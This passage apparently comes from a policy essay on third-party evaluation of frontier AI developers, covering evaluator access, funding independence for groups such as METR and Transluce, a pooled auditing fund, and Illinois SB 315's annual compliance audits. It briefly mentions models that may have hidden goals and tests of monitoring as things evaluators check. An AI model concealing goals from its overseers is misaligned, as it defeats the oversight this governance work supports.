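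Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. The agreement determines evaluators' access and resources, but the influence of their findings depends on what the developer does afterwards. A developer could agree, for example, not to give its staff a new model until its managers have answered every serious warning in writing.

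### Paying for evaluators

Transluce will take no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and desks. METR has a similar policy. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious reason to please the developer, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for resources. METR could not have analysed over a thousand long transcripts in the summer without free access to OpenAI's models and unusually high rate limits.

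Someone other than the developer has to pay the evaluators' salaries. In late 2025, METR (2025) appealed for donations, writing that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The free model use in the Hugging Face investigation, which involved six days on site, was worth $400,000, or 8% of the amount for one line of work. Donors can also prefer certain findings. A donor who is worried about AI might be disappointed by a reassuring report, so evaluators should publish who funds them.

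A pooled fund, like the one that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat, would reduce both problems. If five developers each contributed $4 million a year, the fund could support four lines of work at $5 million each, including computing power. The developers would pay the same whatever the evaluators found and could not withdraw their money during an assessment. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can judge whether a model has hidden goals. The fund could at least choose among the qualified ones without asking the developer which it prefers.

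### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 will give some outside scrutiny a legal basis. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. The developers must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with these requirements.

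This annual audit could fill part of the gap that thezvi identified, because an auditor would have to check whether a company did what the law requires. It would not replace an embedded assessment, for the same reasons that a yearly governance audit can't replace tests of the monitoring.

The developer also hires its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did under the old scheme, so it could replace one whose report it disliked. Developers could make the audits more credible by letting an independent committee appoint the auditor to a term of several years, and by giving the auditor the embedded evaluators' unredacted reports. The auditor could then check the developer's claims about which weaknesses it had fixed.
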